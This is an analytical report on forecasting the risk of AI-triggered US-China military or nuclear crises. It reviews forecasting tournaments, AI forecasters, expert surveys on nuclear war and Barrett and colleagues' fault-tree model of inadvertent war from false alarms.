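By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, including four on AI benchmarks. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups badly underestimated how well AI would do on those benchmarks. The table gives the average probability each group assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
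|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Experts did better here but worse on green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts seem to have leaned toward rapid change everywhere and happened to be right about AI. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

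Judging by the first result, panels of superforecasters would probably have been too slow to expect capable autonomous weapons. It is less clear which way this biases their estimate of a crisis, because faster progress puts more AI systems into the field but may also make each one less likely to fail.

In the tournament, individual forecasters of either kind were no more accurate than a program that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. The median of many forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was only weak evidence that it beat the no-change program and none that it beat the trend program. The programs did well partly because many of the questions asked about unlikely events that didn't happen, and a program that always predicts "no crisis" would likewise score well until a crisis happened.

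Participants' accuracy on the short questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk, although the institute had hoped to establish a link. So readers can't yet use the scores to decide whether to believe the experts' 20% or the superforecasters' 9%.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now forecast about as well as the best humans on ordinary tournament questions. The Forecasting Research Institute compares the two on ForecastBench, a test that draws half its questions from prediction platforms, where people bet or forecast on world events, and half from data series such as share prices. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, found that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically level with superforecasters. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters on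 the questions from prediction platforms. Earlier, when superforecasters still led by 0.017 Brier points, the institute had expected parity around November.

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs a contest between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals won by 0.26 points a question, which is effectively a tie, compared with 20 points about a year earlier.

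Good Judgment disputes the comparison on ForecastBench. It points out that the human scores date from July 2024 and come from superforecasters who worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, without the teamwork that made them good. The company has a commercial interest in the dispute, but the institute also concedes that its human baseline is old, and it promised a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026. The Metaculus result is harder to dismiss because its professional forecasters competed in the same season as the bots.

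A more serious objection for estimating the risk of AI-triggered crises is that ForecastBench supplies the current market price on its platform questions, and a system can do well by staying close to it. Dominus (2026) checked the entries as of August 11 and found that none, including the superforecasters' median, reliably beat the price. Nobody runs a busy market on whether a Chinese drone will misidentify an American ship, so human and machine forecasters would have no such price to rely on.

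Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that nobody yet knows how far AI systems' forecasting skill extends to questions about conditional probabilities. A study of AI-triggered crises would consist largely of such questions.

AI forecasting systems can clearly handle more questions than human forecasters can. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) writes that a system can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. He works with an AI forecasting company, though a year earlier he thought such systems couldn't match the best humans. The systems' speed makes it practical to ask hundreds of questions about unlikely events, and the number of questions matters a great deal when events are rare.

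### Eighty years without nuclear war

Forecasts of rare events are hard to score even when there is a long record, as there is for nuclear war. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. If the risk were 0.1% a year, the chance of eighty years without nuclear war would be 0.92. If it were 1% a year, the chance would be 0.45. This record is therefore only about twice as likely under the lower figure, so someone who initially thought the two equally plausible should now give the lower one about two chances in three.

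| Annual probability | Chance of 80 years without the event | Chance of 5 years without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.99 | 0.9995 |
| 0.1% | 0.92 | 0.995 |
| 1% | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| 2% | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 5% | 0.02 | 0.77 |

The record counts heavily against a risk as high as 5% a year, but it barely helps distinguish 0.01% from 0.1%, because the same history would be nearly as likely under either rate. It would take about 330 peaceful years to favor 0.1% over 1% by odds of 20 to 1. The right-hand column is closer to the situation for AI-triggered crises, since armed forces have used these systems widely for only a few years. Five years without a crisis would favor 0.1% over 1% by odds of 1.05 to 1.

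Changing the scoring rule doesn't help. A forecaster who says 1% every year for eighty peaceful years receives a total logarithmic penalty of 0.80, and one who says 0.1% receives 0.08. The difference, 0.72, is the logarithm of the same two-to-one ratio. Logarithmic scoring gives a larger penalty for dismissing a catastrophe that then happens, but it can't add information to the record of peaceful years.

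The calculation also treats every year alike. If the risk had been 20% in 1962 and close to zero in all the other years, the chance of the same peaceful record would be 0.8, and we could infer little about the next crisis from the average. Tetlock and colleagues write that researchers get only one run of history. The true risk between 1997 and 2022 could have been 5% a year, and the world got lucky, or it could have been a billion times smaller.

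Pooling many different rare events is a partial solution. Suppose a forecaster gives 1% to each of 500 unrelated events. If those probabilities are right, about five should happen, and there is an 88% chance of at least three. If the true probabilities are 0.1%, that chance is about 1.4%. Such a test would show whether events the forecaster puts at 1% happen about that often or much less often, and AI systems make it easy to run. But the test would use other questions, so whether its result carries over to a clash between two nuclear powers is a matter of judgment, and the 2022 tournament gives little reason to expect that it does.

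### Scoring the events that come before a crisis

The usual remedy is to forecast precursors, which are less serious, more frequent events that would probably have to happen before a crisis. For military AI, these might include dangerous encounters between drones and crewed ships, official protests about an autonomous system, or automated cyber defenses that hit the wrong network. Questions about them resolve within months, so forecasters build a track record.

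A forecast of precursors gives the probability of a crisis only when multiplied by the chance that a precursor leads to one. Suppose forecasters accurately predict five dangerous drone encounters a year. If one in a hundred leads to a crisis, the annual risk is about 5%. If one in ten thousand does, it is 0.05%. The tournament scores the forecast of five encounters but not the chance that an encounter leads to a crisis, so the annual risk remains uncertain by a factor of a hundred.

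The history of precursors gives some evidence about that second number, the chance that an encounter leads to a crisis. By the rule that Barrett and colleagues used, fifty encounters without a crisis would put the chance for the next one at about 2%. This assumes that the encounters are alike, but a collision during a trade dispute is a different event from a collision during a blockade of Taiwan. It also assumes that analysts know about every encounter, and governments often keep them secret.

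People also disagree about what counts as a close call. One team in the 2022 tournament wrote that forecasters with higher estimates tended to put more weight on Cold War near misses, such as the Cuban Missile Crisis. Some teams also noted that any adjustment for near misses was subjective. People can read the same incident as proof that the safeguards worked or that luck prevented a war. In Tetlock's 1997 group, people who thought nuclear deterrence was fragile also counted more moments when the Cold War had nearly turned nuclear (a correlation of 0.79). A count of precursors therefore partly reflects the counter's opinion of how fragile deterrence is, which the count is supposed to test.

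The planned US-China incident channel could produce a shared count of incidents if both sides used it. Even then, the count would need careful interpretation, because a channel that worked well would bring in more reports even as the actual number of incidents fell.

Precursor forecasts are more reliable for estimating changes in risk. If the chance that a drone encounter becomes a crisis stays about the same, twice as many encounters mean roughly twice the risk, whatever that chance is. Comparing drone encounters with false alarms in an early-warning system is harder, since a false alarm may be a hundred times rarer and a thousand times more dangerous. An analyst has to work out what else would have to go wrong for each kind of incident to become a crisis.

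## Published forecasts of nuclear war and of AI in nuclear command

For decades, researchers have asked specialists to estimate the probability of nuclear war. More recently, they have also asked about AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems through which leaders receive warning and give nuclear orders. An AI-triggered crisis is a broader event than either, and presumably more likely than nuclear war. But these forecasts are among the closest precedents for a US-China crisis panel, and the forecasters disagreed a great deal.

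### Surveys from 1997 to 2022

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) includes a table of the main earlier surveys before reporting its own. In 2005 Richard Lugar, a US senator, polled 79 specialists in nonproliferation and national security. In 2015 the Project for the Study of the 21st Century (PS21) polled 50 national security experts. The table also covers the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 and *Russia-Ukraine Conflict* (2022), with forecasts from 13 professional forecasters Metaculus recruited after Russia invaded Ukraine. The table's yearly rates assume that the risk was the same in every year a question covered.

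| Forecast | Event | Median | Per year | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetlock's 1997 group, 11 nuclear specialists | Use of nuclear weapons in combat by 2047 | 29% | 0.7% | None so far |
| Lugar, 2005 | Nuclear attack within ten years | 20% | 2.2% | None |
| PS21, 2015 | Nuclear war deadlier than the Second World War | 5% or 6.8% | 0.2% or 0.45% | None so far |
| Metaculus, 2022 | Full-scale nuclear war beginning in 2022 | 0.35% | 0.35% | None |
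| 2022 tournament, 37 superforecasters | Nuclear weapon killing over 1,000 people by the end of 2024 | 1.5% | 0.7% | None |
| 2022 tournament, 4 nuclear specialists | The same | 2% | 0.9% | None |
| 2022 tournament, 88 superforecasters | Nuclear weapons killing over 10% of humanity by 2030 | 0.5% | 0.06% | None so far |
| 2022 tournament, 13 nuclear specialists | The same | 1% | 0.1% | None so far |

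PS21 has two figures because Williams and colleagues give its result as 5% over 25 years in one place and 6.8% by 2030 in another.

Much of the spread in these forecasts comes from how the questions are worded. "Nuclear attack" includes a single terrorist bomb, which may be why Lugar's respondents, answering four years after September 11, gave the highest yearly rate. A war that kills a tenth of humanity is a far more extreme event.

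None of these events has happened, but that is weak evidence about which forecasts were right, as is the longer record since 1945. The absence of such events since 2005 favors a risk of 0.1% a year over Lugar's 2.2% by odds of only about 1.6 to 1.

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that participants in the 2022 tournament disagreed about which base rate to start from. Some counted Hiroshima and Nagasaki as one or two hostile uses in 77 years, which gives 1.3% or 2.6% a year. Others excluded the Second World War as an exception and started from zero. One team wrote that this choice could change the answer by a factor of ten or more. Participants also disagreed about whether the war in Ukraine had made the next two years unusually dangerous. The superforecasters' median forecasts were 1.5% by the end of 2024 and 4% by the end of 2030, or about 0.7% a year through 2024 and 0.4% a year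 afterward, which suggests that as a group they thought it had.

Estimates can also differ widely because each one combines several judgments. In March 2022, eight forecasters from the group Samotsvety estimated the chance of dying in a nuclear strike on London. That estimate depends on how likely it is that a nuclear war will start, that a warhead will hit London and that the person will still be there. If two forecasters differ by a factor of five on each of the three, always in the same direction, their final estimates differ by a factor of 125. An AI-triggered nuclear war would involve at least as many steps.

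Scoblic, a nuclear specialist at the think tank New America, collaborated with Tetlock's research team to write a critique of the Samotsvety forecast. He was reluctant to estimate the probability of nuclear war but did so to show where he and the forecasters disagreed.

Scouras (2019) is more pessimistic about forecasting nuclear war. In *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, he writes that estimates of its likelihood rest largely on intuition and range from zero to certainty.

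### The 2024 study

Williams and colleagues ran the largest survey of nuclear experts so far, a joint project of the Forecasting Research Institute and Open Nuclear Network. They emailed 514 specialists and accepted those with at least five years of relevant work, or two years and a graduate degree. Between March and May 2024, 110 experts and 41 superforecasters completed a first survey about what might cause a nuclear war. All but three of them completed a second survey that summer about policies to prevent nuclear war. The median participant spent nine hours on the two surveys.

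The main question was whether a nuclear catastrophe would occur by 2045. Williams and colleagues define this as nuclear weapons killing more than 10 million people within a five-year period.

| Group | Median | Middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 110 experts | 5% | 1% to 18.5% |
| 41 superforecasters | 1% | 0.15% to 2.3% |
| 401 members of the public | 10% | 1% to 35% |

The experts' median is about 0.25% a year and the superforecasters' about 0.05%. Both groups thought conflict between Russia and NATO was the most likely cause, but they spread the risk fairly evenly across five rivalries. The 12 experts who chose to answer on China and the United States gave that rivalry a median share of 15% of the risk, and the other 98 gave it 10%. Multiplying these shares by the overall 5% gives a probability between 0.5% and 0.75% for a US-China nuclear catastrophe by 2045, though the study does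 not report this figure.

Twelve specialists is a small number for the rivalry that matters most here. The survey was offered only in English, a quarter of the experts were born in the United States, and very few came from East Asia. Williams and colleagues call this disappointing. Most of the experts also worked at universities and think tanks, so the study provides little evidence of what Chinese or American officers believe about their own systems.

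The researchers also asked everyone to guess the median expert's answer, as the organizers of the 2022 tournament had. The third of experts whose guesses were least accurate gave a median estimate of 25% for a catastrophe, compared with 2% for the third whose guesses were most accurate. However, experts who were good at guessing their colleagues' answers about events before 2030 tended to give higher estimates of catastrophe, so the two tests give conflicting evidence about whether to discount the high estimates.

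### How the conditional questions worked

In the first survey, participants considered events that might happen by 2030, such as a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. They estimated the probability of each event, and the probability of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045 if the event happened and if it didn't. The relative risk is a person's probability of catastrophe given the event, divided by their original estimate of the probability of catastrophe.

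These answers have to fit together. If C is the catastrophe and E is the event, then

P(C) = P(E) × P(C | E) + (1 − P(E)) × P(C | not E)

A hypothetical expert who gave the median answer to every question would put the probability of a catastrophe at 5% and of an invasion of Taiwan at 25%. If an invasion happened, this expert would multiply the risk of catastrophe by 2.3, to 11.5%. Futures with an invasion therefore account for 2.9 of the 5 percentage points. The other 2.1 points come from futures without one, where the risk must be about 2.8%.

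The formula also means that the original estimate must lie between the two conditional ones. For example, an estimate of 5% overall is inconsistent with 4% if there is an invasion and 3% if there isn't. Williams and colleagues dropped answers like that, along with answers that contradicted the person's written reasons. They removed fewer than 5% of the forecasts, but 50 of the 151 participants lost at least one. The participants were paid, careful and mostly experts, though the survey was long. Organizers of a crisis panel could use software to flag inconsistent probabilities while people are still answering, so that they can correct their estimates.

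Median forecasts can look inconsistent even when each expert's answers are coherent. The median expert thought an invasion of Taiwan would multiply the risk by 2.3, but that a conflict between China and the United States that killed more than 500 people in a year would multiply it by only 1.8. The second event sounds more dangerous, because the United States might stay out of a war over Taiwan. Only 36 experts answered, and for both events the middle half of their answers ran from no change to roughly a fivefold increase, so the order is probably noise. Ranking AI incidents by relative risk would require a larger panel or larger differences between incidents.

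Relative risk in this first survey also combines an event's effect on the risk of war with what the event reveals about that risk. If forecasters learned that an American drone had sunk a Chinese patrol boat, they would raise their estimate of war because the sinking might provoke retaliation, and also because it would show that the two navies were operating close together with poor controls. Governments deciding what to prevent need to know only the effect of the event itself. In the second survey, Williams and colleagues told participants to count only what a policy would cause and to ignore what its adoption would reveal about the state of the world.

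The answers about nuclear detonations are the most relevant to AI. Williams and colleagues asked about detonations before 2030, excluding tests, and used Barrett and colleagues' three categories.

| Detonation before 2030 | Probability: experts | Probability: superforecasters | Relative risk: experts | Relative risk: superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate | 1.0% | 0.5% | 4 | 6.7 |
| Inadvertent | 1.3% | 0.1% | 3 | 3 |
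| Accidental | 1.0% | 0.05% | 1 | 1 |

The two groups agreed that an inadvertent detonation, in which a state wrongly believes it is under attack, would triple the risk of catastrophe, but their estimates of how likely one is differed by a factor of 13. A faulty AI warning system would cause harm through this kind of mistake, so the disagreement makes that risk harder to estimate too. About 15% of participants thought an accidental detonation would lower the risk, because the shock might push governments to act. A bad accident with military AI could have the same effect, so an incident may not make war more likely.

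### An agreement on AI in nuclear command

The second survey included one policy on AI. The P5 (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) would jointly write a framework for assessing the risks of AI models in NC3, then stop using any models rated high-risk under the framework. The framework would consider characteristics of each model, including its transparency, error rate, alignment and vulnerability to cyberattack, as well as the importance of its task and how much autonomy it has. The five would also begin talks on AI-enabled cyberattacks against NC3.

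This counted as done only if the framework existed by January 1, 2027, and the five had declared a moratorium on "some applications" of AI. That threshold is low, because a ban on letting a chatbot launch missiles would probably meet it, and none of the five is likely to want to allow that anyway. Some participants may have pictured a token agreement and others a serious one.

The two most popular policies were a crisis communications network and failsafe reviews. The network would be an encrypted, damage-resistant link between the leaders of all nuclear-armed states. In a failsafe review, each state would examine its own systems for ways that false alarms, malfunctions or human errors could lead to a launch.

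| Policy | Relative risk: experts | Relative risk: superforecasters | Chance of adoption: experts | Chance of adoption: superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI risk assessment | 0.80 | 0.93 | 20% | 9% |
| Crisis communications network | 0.75 | 0.85 | 15% | 10% |
| Failsafe reviews | 0.80 | 0.90 | 15% | 7% |

A relative risk of 0.80 means that the policy would cut the probability of catastrophe by a fifth, or about half a percentage point by 2045 for the median expert. No participant thought the AI policy would raise the risk, but 22% of experts thought it would make no difference.

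Multiplying each policy's risk reduction by its chance of adoption gives a rough estimate of its value today. By the experts' estimates, the AI policy ranks slightly ahead, at 4%, against 3.8% for the network and 3% for the reviews. By the superforecasters' estimates, it ranks last, at 0.6%, against 1.5% for the network and 0.7% for the reviews. The two groups would therefore give a government different advice about AI, even though they roughly agree on which policies would reduce the risk most if adopted.

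The experts seem to expect some overlap between the policies' benefits. Multiplying their medians for all six general policies gives a relative risk of 0.35, but they put the whole package at 0.5. Overlap makes sense for the three policies in the table, since a failsafe review, a ban on risky models and a phone call between presidents might each stop the same false alarm. The superforecasters' answers show no such overlap. Multiplying their medians gives 0.64, and they put the package at 0.58.

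None of this covers most of the AI systems that could start a crisis, such as a drone boat that rams a destroyer or a chatbot that misidentifies a ship's cargo, because they aren't part of NC3. The result for regular high-level nuclear talks between Washington and Beijing, which would also cover emerging technologies, may be more relevant to those systems. The median expert, of only ten who answered, thought such talks would cut the risk by 25% and gave them a 45% chance of happening.

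Alexander Sorg presented an article version of the study at Harvard in October 2025. The seminar notice, Harvard Kennedy School's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war* (2025), gives the same headline figures of 5% and 1% and again identifies crisis communication as the most promising policy. It doesn't mention AI.

### A promise to keep humans in control

Williams and colleagues also asked how likely it is that, by January 1, 2030, every state with declared nuclear weapons will have stated that humans will remain in control of launching them. This covers the P5, India, Pakistan and North Korea, but not Israel, because it has never declared its arsenal. Each statement must be public and explicitly mention human control, but it need not mention AI.

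The United States, Britain and France had already made a joint statement that would qualify. In November 2024, a few weeks after the study came out, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, so China arguably qualifies too. North Korea could still prevent the question from resolving yes on its own.

A yes would be only modestly reassuring, since a president who personally orders a launch because an AI system misread a radar signal would still have kept the promise. The Western statement goes further by promising human involvement in actions critical to both "informing" and executing a decision, but the question could resolve yes without the other states promising this.

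### Neural networks in nuclear command by 2028

*Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (Wehsener, Walker and colleagues, 2022) contains the most specific published forecast about AI and nuclear weapons. The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, wrote the questions with Metaculus, and a team of Metaculus's professional forecasters answered them.

One question was whether each country would make a neural network an essential part of its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) by January 1, 2028. Planning a missile's trajectory, choosing or ranking targets, cleaning up noisy signals and resisting jamming would all count, even if an older system checked the results, but software for war games would not. The median forecast was 20% for the United States and 15% for China.

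Those figures look surprisingly low because the question also required credible public evidence by January 1, 2038. Each forecast is therefore the probability that the country does it multiplied by the probability that the world finds out. This also explains why China's figure is lower, even though the forecasters thought China was more likely to do it because Beijing had made AI a strategic priority and had fewer old systems to work around. One forecaster's numbers show the effect.

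| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network in NC3 by 2028 | 60% | 70% |
| Public by 2038, if so | 35% | 15% |
| Resulting forecast | 21% | 10.5% |
| Chance that it happened, if nothing is public by 2038 | 49% | 66% |

The last row is calculated from the others. For China, there is a 59.5% chance that it happens and stays secret and a 30% chance that it doesn't happen. If no evidence appears, the chance that it happened in secret is 59.5/89.5, or about two-thirds. The question would then resolve as "no" even though this forecaster would still think the true answer was probably "yes".

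It is therefore a serious mistake to read the 15% as the probability that China puts neural networks into NC3. Dividing it by the chance of disclosure doesn't give that probability either, because the other forecasters' views on secrecy aren't published. If they had all assumed a 15% chance of disclosure, the group's forecast would imply that China was certain to put neural networks into NC3.

The same team answered several other questions about the United States and China. Most of them run until January 2028.

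| Event before 2028 | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Chinese military action in contested territory, with at least five deaths | 27% |
| US-China air or sea incident with military casualties | 19% |
| Chinese nuclear test detonation | 8% |
| China formally abandons its no-first-use pledge | 5% |

The question on armed uncrewed vessels should be closer to resolution. The forecasters' median date for the US Navy to field one outside tests and exercises was September 2025, and for China's navy May 2026. Both dates have passed, but the forecasters thought the event had only an even chance of happening by then, so this doesn't show that either navy has fielded one. In 2022, some of them suspected that both navies already had such vessels and hadn't said so. Only credible public reporting can resolve the question, so secrecy is a problem here too.

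The 19% for an air or sea incident, or about 4% a year, is the closest of these to an AI-triggered crisis. The forecasters lowered their estimate because both sides were using more drones, and shooting down a drone causes no casualties. A confrontation over a drone therefore wouldn't count, even though it could be just the kind of crisis that Sisson has in mind.

### Judging outcomes that governments hide

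Secrecy affects every way of checking a forecast. The Metaculus team thought the true probability of a Chinese nuclear test was above 8%, but also that a small test might never become public. They argued over whether the 2020 clash between Chinese and Indian troops in the Galwan Valley would have met their definition of military action, because public sources didn't establish which side of the Line of Actual Control it happened on. That clash killed 20 Indian soldiers, and the facts of a software fault on a warship will be even harder to establish.

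Governments can also affect how a detonation is classified by what they say about it. Under the rules of the 2024 study, a detonation counts as accidental if the state responsible says so or if nobody claims responsibility. It counts as deliberate if the state responsible doesn't call it accidental or inadvertent. An unclaimed detonation could count as both, and a state that attacked on purpose could lie to get the attack recorded as an accident. AI makes this lie easier because outsiders would find it hard to disprove a claim that the software malfunctioned.

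Underreporting distorts comparisons between countries most. Suppose the United States and China each had 20 serious failures of military AI, and that 35% of the American ones and 15% of the Chinese ones became public. Observers would count seven American failures and three Chinese ones, and might conclude that American systems were more than twice as dangerous. This would give the more open government a reason to disclose less.

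Forecasters can estimate separately how likely an event is and how likely it is to become public if it happens. Only the product of the two probabilities needs to be scored against public outcomes. This doesn't reveal who was right about events that stay secret, but it stops readers from mistaking low disclosure for low risk. Organizers can also choose events that are hard to hide, such as deaths, formal protests and ships that fail to return to port. The planned US-China incident channel might eventually let both governments confirm outcomes privately to a scorer they both trust, though it is hard to imagine either doing so for NC3.

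### The 2026 survey of AI risks

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports forecasts made in May and June 2026 by AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. They estimated the probability that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. The superforecasters were more worried than the experts, which is unusual.

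Both groups thought that if such an event happened, there was a one-in-four chance of it coming by 2031 and an even chance by 2035. For the experts, that implies an overall probability of roughly 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035. Participants most often expected the cause to be cyberattacks or errors in critical infrastructure, followed by autonomous or AI-assisted military systems.

None of the headline questions concerned a war between states, and the 50-death threshold is a poor test for military crises. An AI-guided strike that killed 60 people in an existing war could count without starting a new confrontation. If a false AI alarm brought two navies within minutes of shooting at each other, it wouldn't count unless someone died.

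The institute also asked about catastrophes that kill more than 10% of humanity. If AI progresses slowly, the median expert put the chance of an AI-related one at 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100. If AI progresses rapidly, the figures were 1% and 10%. Some participants argued that AI is becoming so involved in other dangers that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. On that view, a nuclear war that began with a faulty AI warning would belong in forecasts of both nuclear risk and AI risk, so adding the two would count it twice.

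## Fault trees for accidental nuclear war

A fault tree is a diagram of the possible causes of an accident, which engineers use to estimate the probability of accidents that have never happened. They start with the accident, called the top event, and list whatever could directly cause it. They then list what could cause each of those things, and stop when they reach events whose probabilities they can estimate. Other people can check these steps more easily than they can check how a forecaster weighed many possible causes at once to put the chance of nuclear war at 1%. An event tree runs the other way, from a starting point such as an alarm to the events that might follow.

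### AND gates and OR gates

Two kinds of gate join the events in a fault tree. An AND gate means that every event below it must happen, and an OR gate means that any one of them is enough. If the events are independent, then

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)

P(A or B) = 1 − (1 − P(A)) × (1 − P(B))

For small probabilities, the OR formula gives almost the same answer as adding. Chances of 1% and 2% combine to 2.98%.

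Suppose a warning system picks up a false signal of a missile launch. The signal reaches the president if a software filter and the duty officer both miss the error, or if someone has accidentally routed the signal around them. Say the filter and the officer each fail independently 10% of the time, and the routing mistake has a 0.5% chance. An AND gate combines the two failures to give 1%, and an OR gate adds the routing mistake to bring the total to about 1.5%. Halving the officer's failure rate would cut the total to 1%, while halving the chance of a routing mistake would cut it only to 1.25%, so the officer's training is the better thing to improve.

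### Common-cause failure

The 1% in that example depends on the filter and the officer failing independently. Suppose instead that a fifth of each one's failures come from a fault that defeats both, such as corrupted data that looks convincing to software and people alike. Each then has a 2% chance of failing from the shared cause and an 8% chance of failing for its own reasons. Engineers call the shared fraction beta (β). If p is the chance that each safeguard fails, then

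P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)² = 0.02 + 0.0064 ≈ 2.6%

A third safeguard of the same kind would reduce the chance of total failure to 0.1% if all three were independent, but only to about 2.1% with the shared cause. Wrongly assuming independence produces a larger relative error when safeguards are more reliable. If each fails only 1% of the time, the chance that two fail together is 0.01% under independence and 0.2% if a fifth of failures are shared, or 20 times as high.

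American and Russian warning systems look for signs of a launch from both satellites and radars, so that an error in one doesn't set off a full alarm. In *False Alarms, True Dangers?* (2016), a RAND paper, Anthony Barrett points out that this doesn't help with errors whose cause lies outside both. In 1980 a faulty computer chip at NORAD, the North American command that runs the warning system, falsely indicated that missiles were heading for the United States. A rocket launched for a harmless purpose could also appear on both kinds of sensor.

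A crisis can also be a common cause. The nuclear analyst Bruce Blair, whom Barrett and colleagues quote, wrote that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and that any two of the three justified a high-confidence warning. When tensions are high, intelligence already points toward an attack, so one faulty sensor is enough to produce such a warning. NORAD also worried that a sensor outage during a crisis might be sabotage, and was prepared to count it as a sign of attack. Tension between the two countries therefore removes a technical safeguard when leaders are most ready to believe a warning.

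### A model of war by false alarm

Barrett and colleagues' 2013 model of inadvertent war is a fault tree whose top event is an American or Russian launch in response to a mistaken warning. They follow the American procedure and assume the Russian one is roughly equivalent.

When one sensor system indicates a launch, NORAD holds a Missile Display Conference to check the signal. If a second sensor system agrees, NORAD calls a Threat Assessment Conference. If NORAD then has high confidence in the warning, it calls a Missile Attack Conference, which brings in the president and the secretary of defense. They must decide whether to launch before incoming missiles could prevent a coordinated counterattack.

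From 1977 to 1983, the United States held 43 to 255 display conferences a year, averaging about 143. It held either two threat assessments a year or none, and it is not known to have ever held an attack conference. In the closest Russian case, in 1995, radars picked up a Norwegian scientific rocket, and Russia's leaders considered a nuclear response before deciding against it.

Barrett and his co-authors treat false alarms as a Poisson process, which means that alarms arrive independently of one another at a constant average rate. If the rate is x per year, the probability of at least one alarm in t years is

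1 − e^(−xt)

Threat assessments averaged 0.86 a year over those seven years, and at that rate the chance of at least one in a given year is 58%. Rates are convenient in a fault tree because the analyst can add them at an OR gate and, at an AND gate, multiply a rate by the probabilities of the other conditions. For example, the annual rate of mistaken launches in calm times is the rate of threat assessments, times the chance that NORAD promotes one to an attack conference, times the chance that leaders then launch.

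The tree has a separate branch for crises because, during a crisis, a lower-level alarm can reach leaders if operators don't explain it in time. If operators take y minutes on average to resolve an alarm and leaders have w minutes to decide, the chance that the alarm is still unexplained at the deadline is e^(−w/y). Barrett, Baum and Hostetler's *Appendix and Supplement* (2013) lists the most likely values for both, including 3.5 minutes for y. The percentages below are calculated from those values.

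| Apparent attack during a crisis | Time to decide | Chance that the alarm is still unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| On Russia, by land-based missiles | 16 minutes | 1% |
| On Russia, by submarines nearby | Almost none | Almost 100% |
| On the United States, by land-based missiles | 20 minutes | 0.3% |
| On the United States, by submarines nearby | 3 minutes | 40% |

The other inputs vary a great deal in quality.

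| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms per year | The yearly counts for 1977 to 1983 | US records |
| Chance of a crisis each year | 0% to 6%, most likely 2% | One to three crises in 50 years |
| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days | The Cuban Missile Crisis |
| Nuclear terrorism that resembles a missile attack | A range of low rates | Lugar's 2005 survey, plus guesses |
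| Share of alarms that seem to show land-based missiles | Anywhere from 0% to 100% | Almost no data |
| Chance that leaders launch on a top-level false alarm in calm times | 33% on average | One case, from 1995 |
| Chance that they launch in a crisis | 50% on average | No cases |

The two countries spend about 14 hours a year in crisis, averaged over these ranges. Those hours account for about half the estimated risk, so the estimated risk per hour is several hundred times as high in a crisis as in calm periods.

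The 33% and 50% come from 1/(n + 2), the rule for events that have never happened, with n equal to one and zero respectively. They are based on almost no evidence about presidents, yet the estimated risk is proportional to them. If the true chances were 1% in calm times and 2% in a crisis, the estimated risk would fall from 2% a year to about 0.07%. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that the weakness of their approach may be most obvious at this step.

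To carry the uncertainty through the tree, they drew 10,000 random combinations of inputs and calculated the annual risk for each. This gave the 2% average, a median of 0.9%, and the interval of 0.02% to 7%. They call these assumptions "Danger Calm" because leaders might launch on a false alarm even when relations are good. Under "Safe Calm", where leaders would believe a warning only during a crisis, the average is 1%, the median is 0.3%, and the interval is 0.001% to 5%. Nuclear terrorism adds little in either case. The median rate of top-level alarms from terrorism is 0.06% a year under Danger Calm, compared with 1% for ordinary false alarms.

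The model also uses the 1/(n + 2) rule for the chance that a threat assessment leads to an attack conference, with n as the number of past threat assessments. As a result, halving the number of false alarms barely changes the expected number that reach the president, because a shorter record gives each alarm a higher estimated chance of going further. If there have been 60 threat assessments and none went further, the rule gives the next one a 1/62 chance, so another 60 would produce 0.97 attack conferences on average. If there had been only 30, the chance would be 1/32, and another 30 would produce 0.94. The researchers noticed a weaker form of this effect in their results, where cutting the false-alarm rate reduced the risk by less than they might have expected.

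They also tested the model against history. The 37 years from 1975 to 2012 without an inadvertent war are enough to reject an annual risk above 8%. The model's 2% is well below that limit, but so is almost any other estimate that anyone has proposed. The false-alarm data were already three decades old in 2013 because NORAD stopped releasing the figures in the mid-1980s.

### Moving submarines back and lowering alert

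The model is more useful for comparing ways to reduce the risk. One option is for each country to keep its missile submarines far enough from the other's coast that their missiles would take as long to arrive as land-based ones. Another is to take nuclear forces off high alert half the time, without letting the other side know when. These are the median annual risks.

| Policy | Danger Calm | Safe Calm |
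|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| One country moves its submarines back | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Both countries move their submarines back | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| One country lowers its alert half the time | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Both countries lower their alert half the time | 0.5% | 0.1% |

Moving submarines reduces the risk because it gives operators time to explain an alarm. For Russia in a crisis, the chance that an alarm remains unexplained falls from almost 100% to about 1%. The result for alert levels is less informative because Barrett and colleagues assume that a false alarm during lowered alert can't lead to a launch. Spending half the time at lowered alert therefore cuts the risk by about half, more or less by definition.

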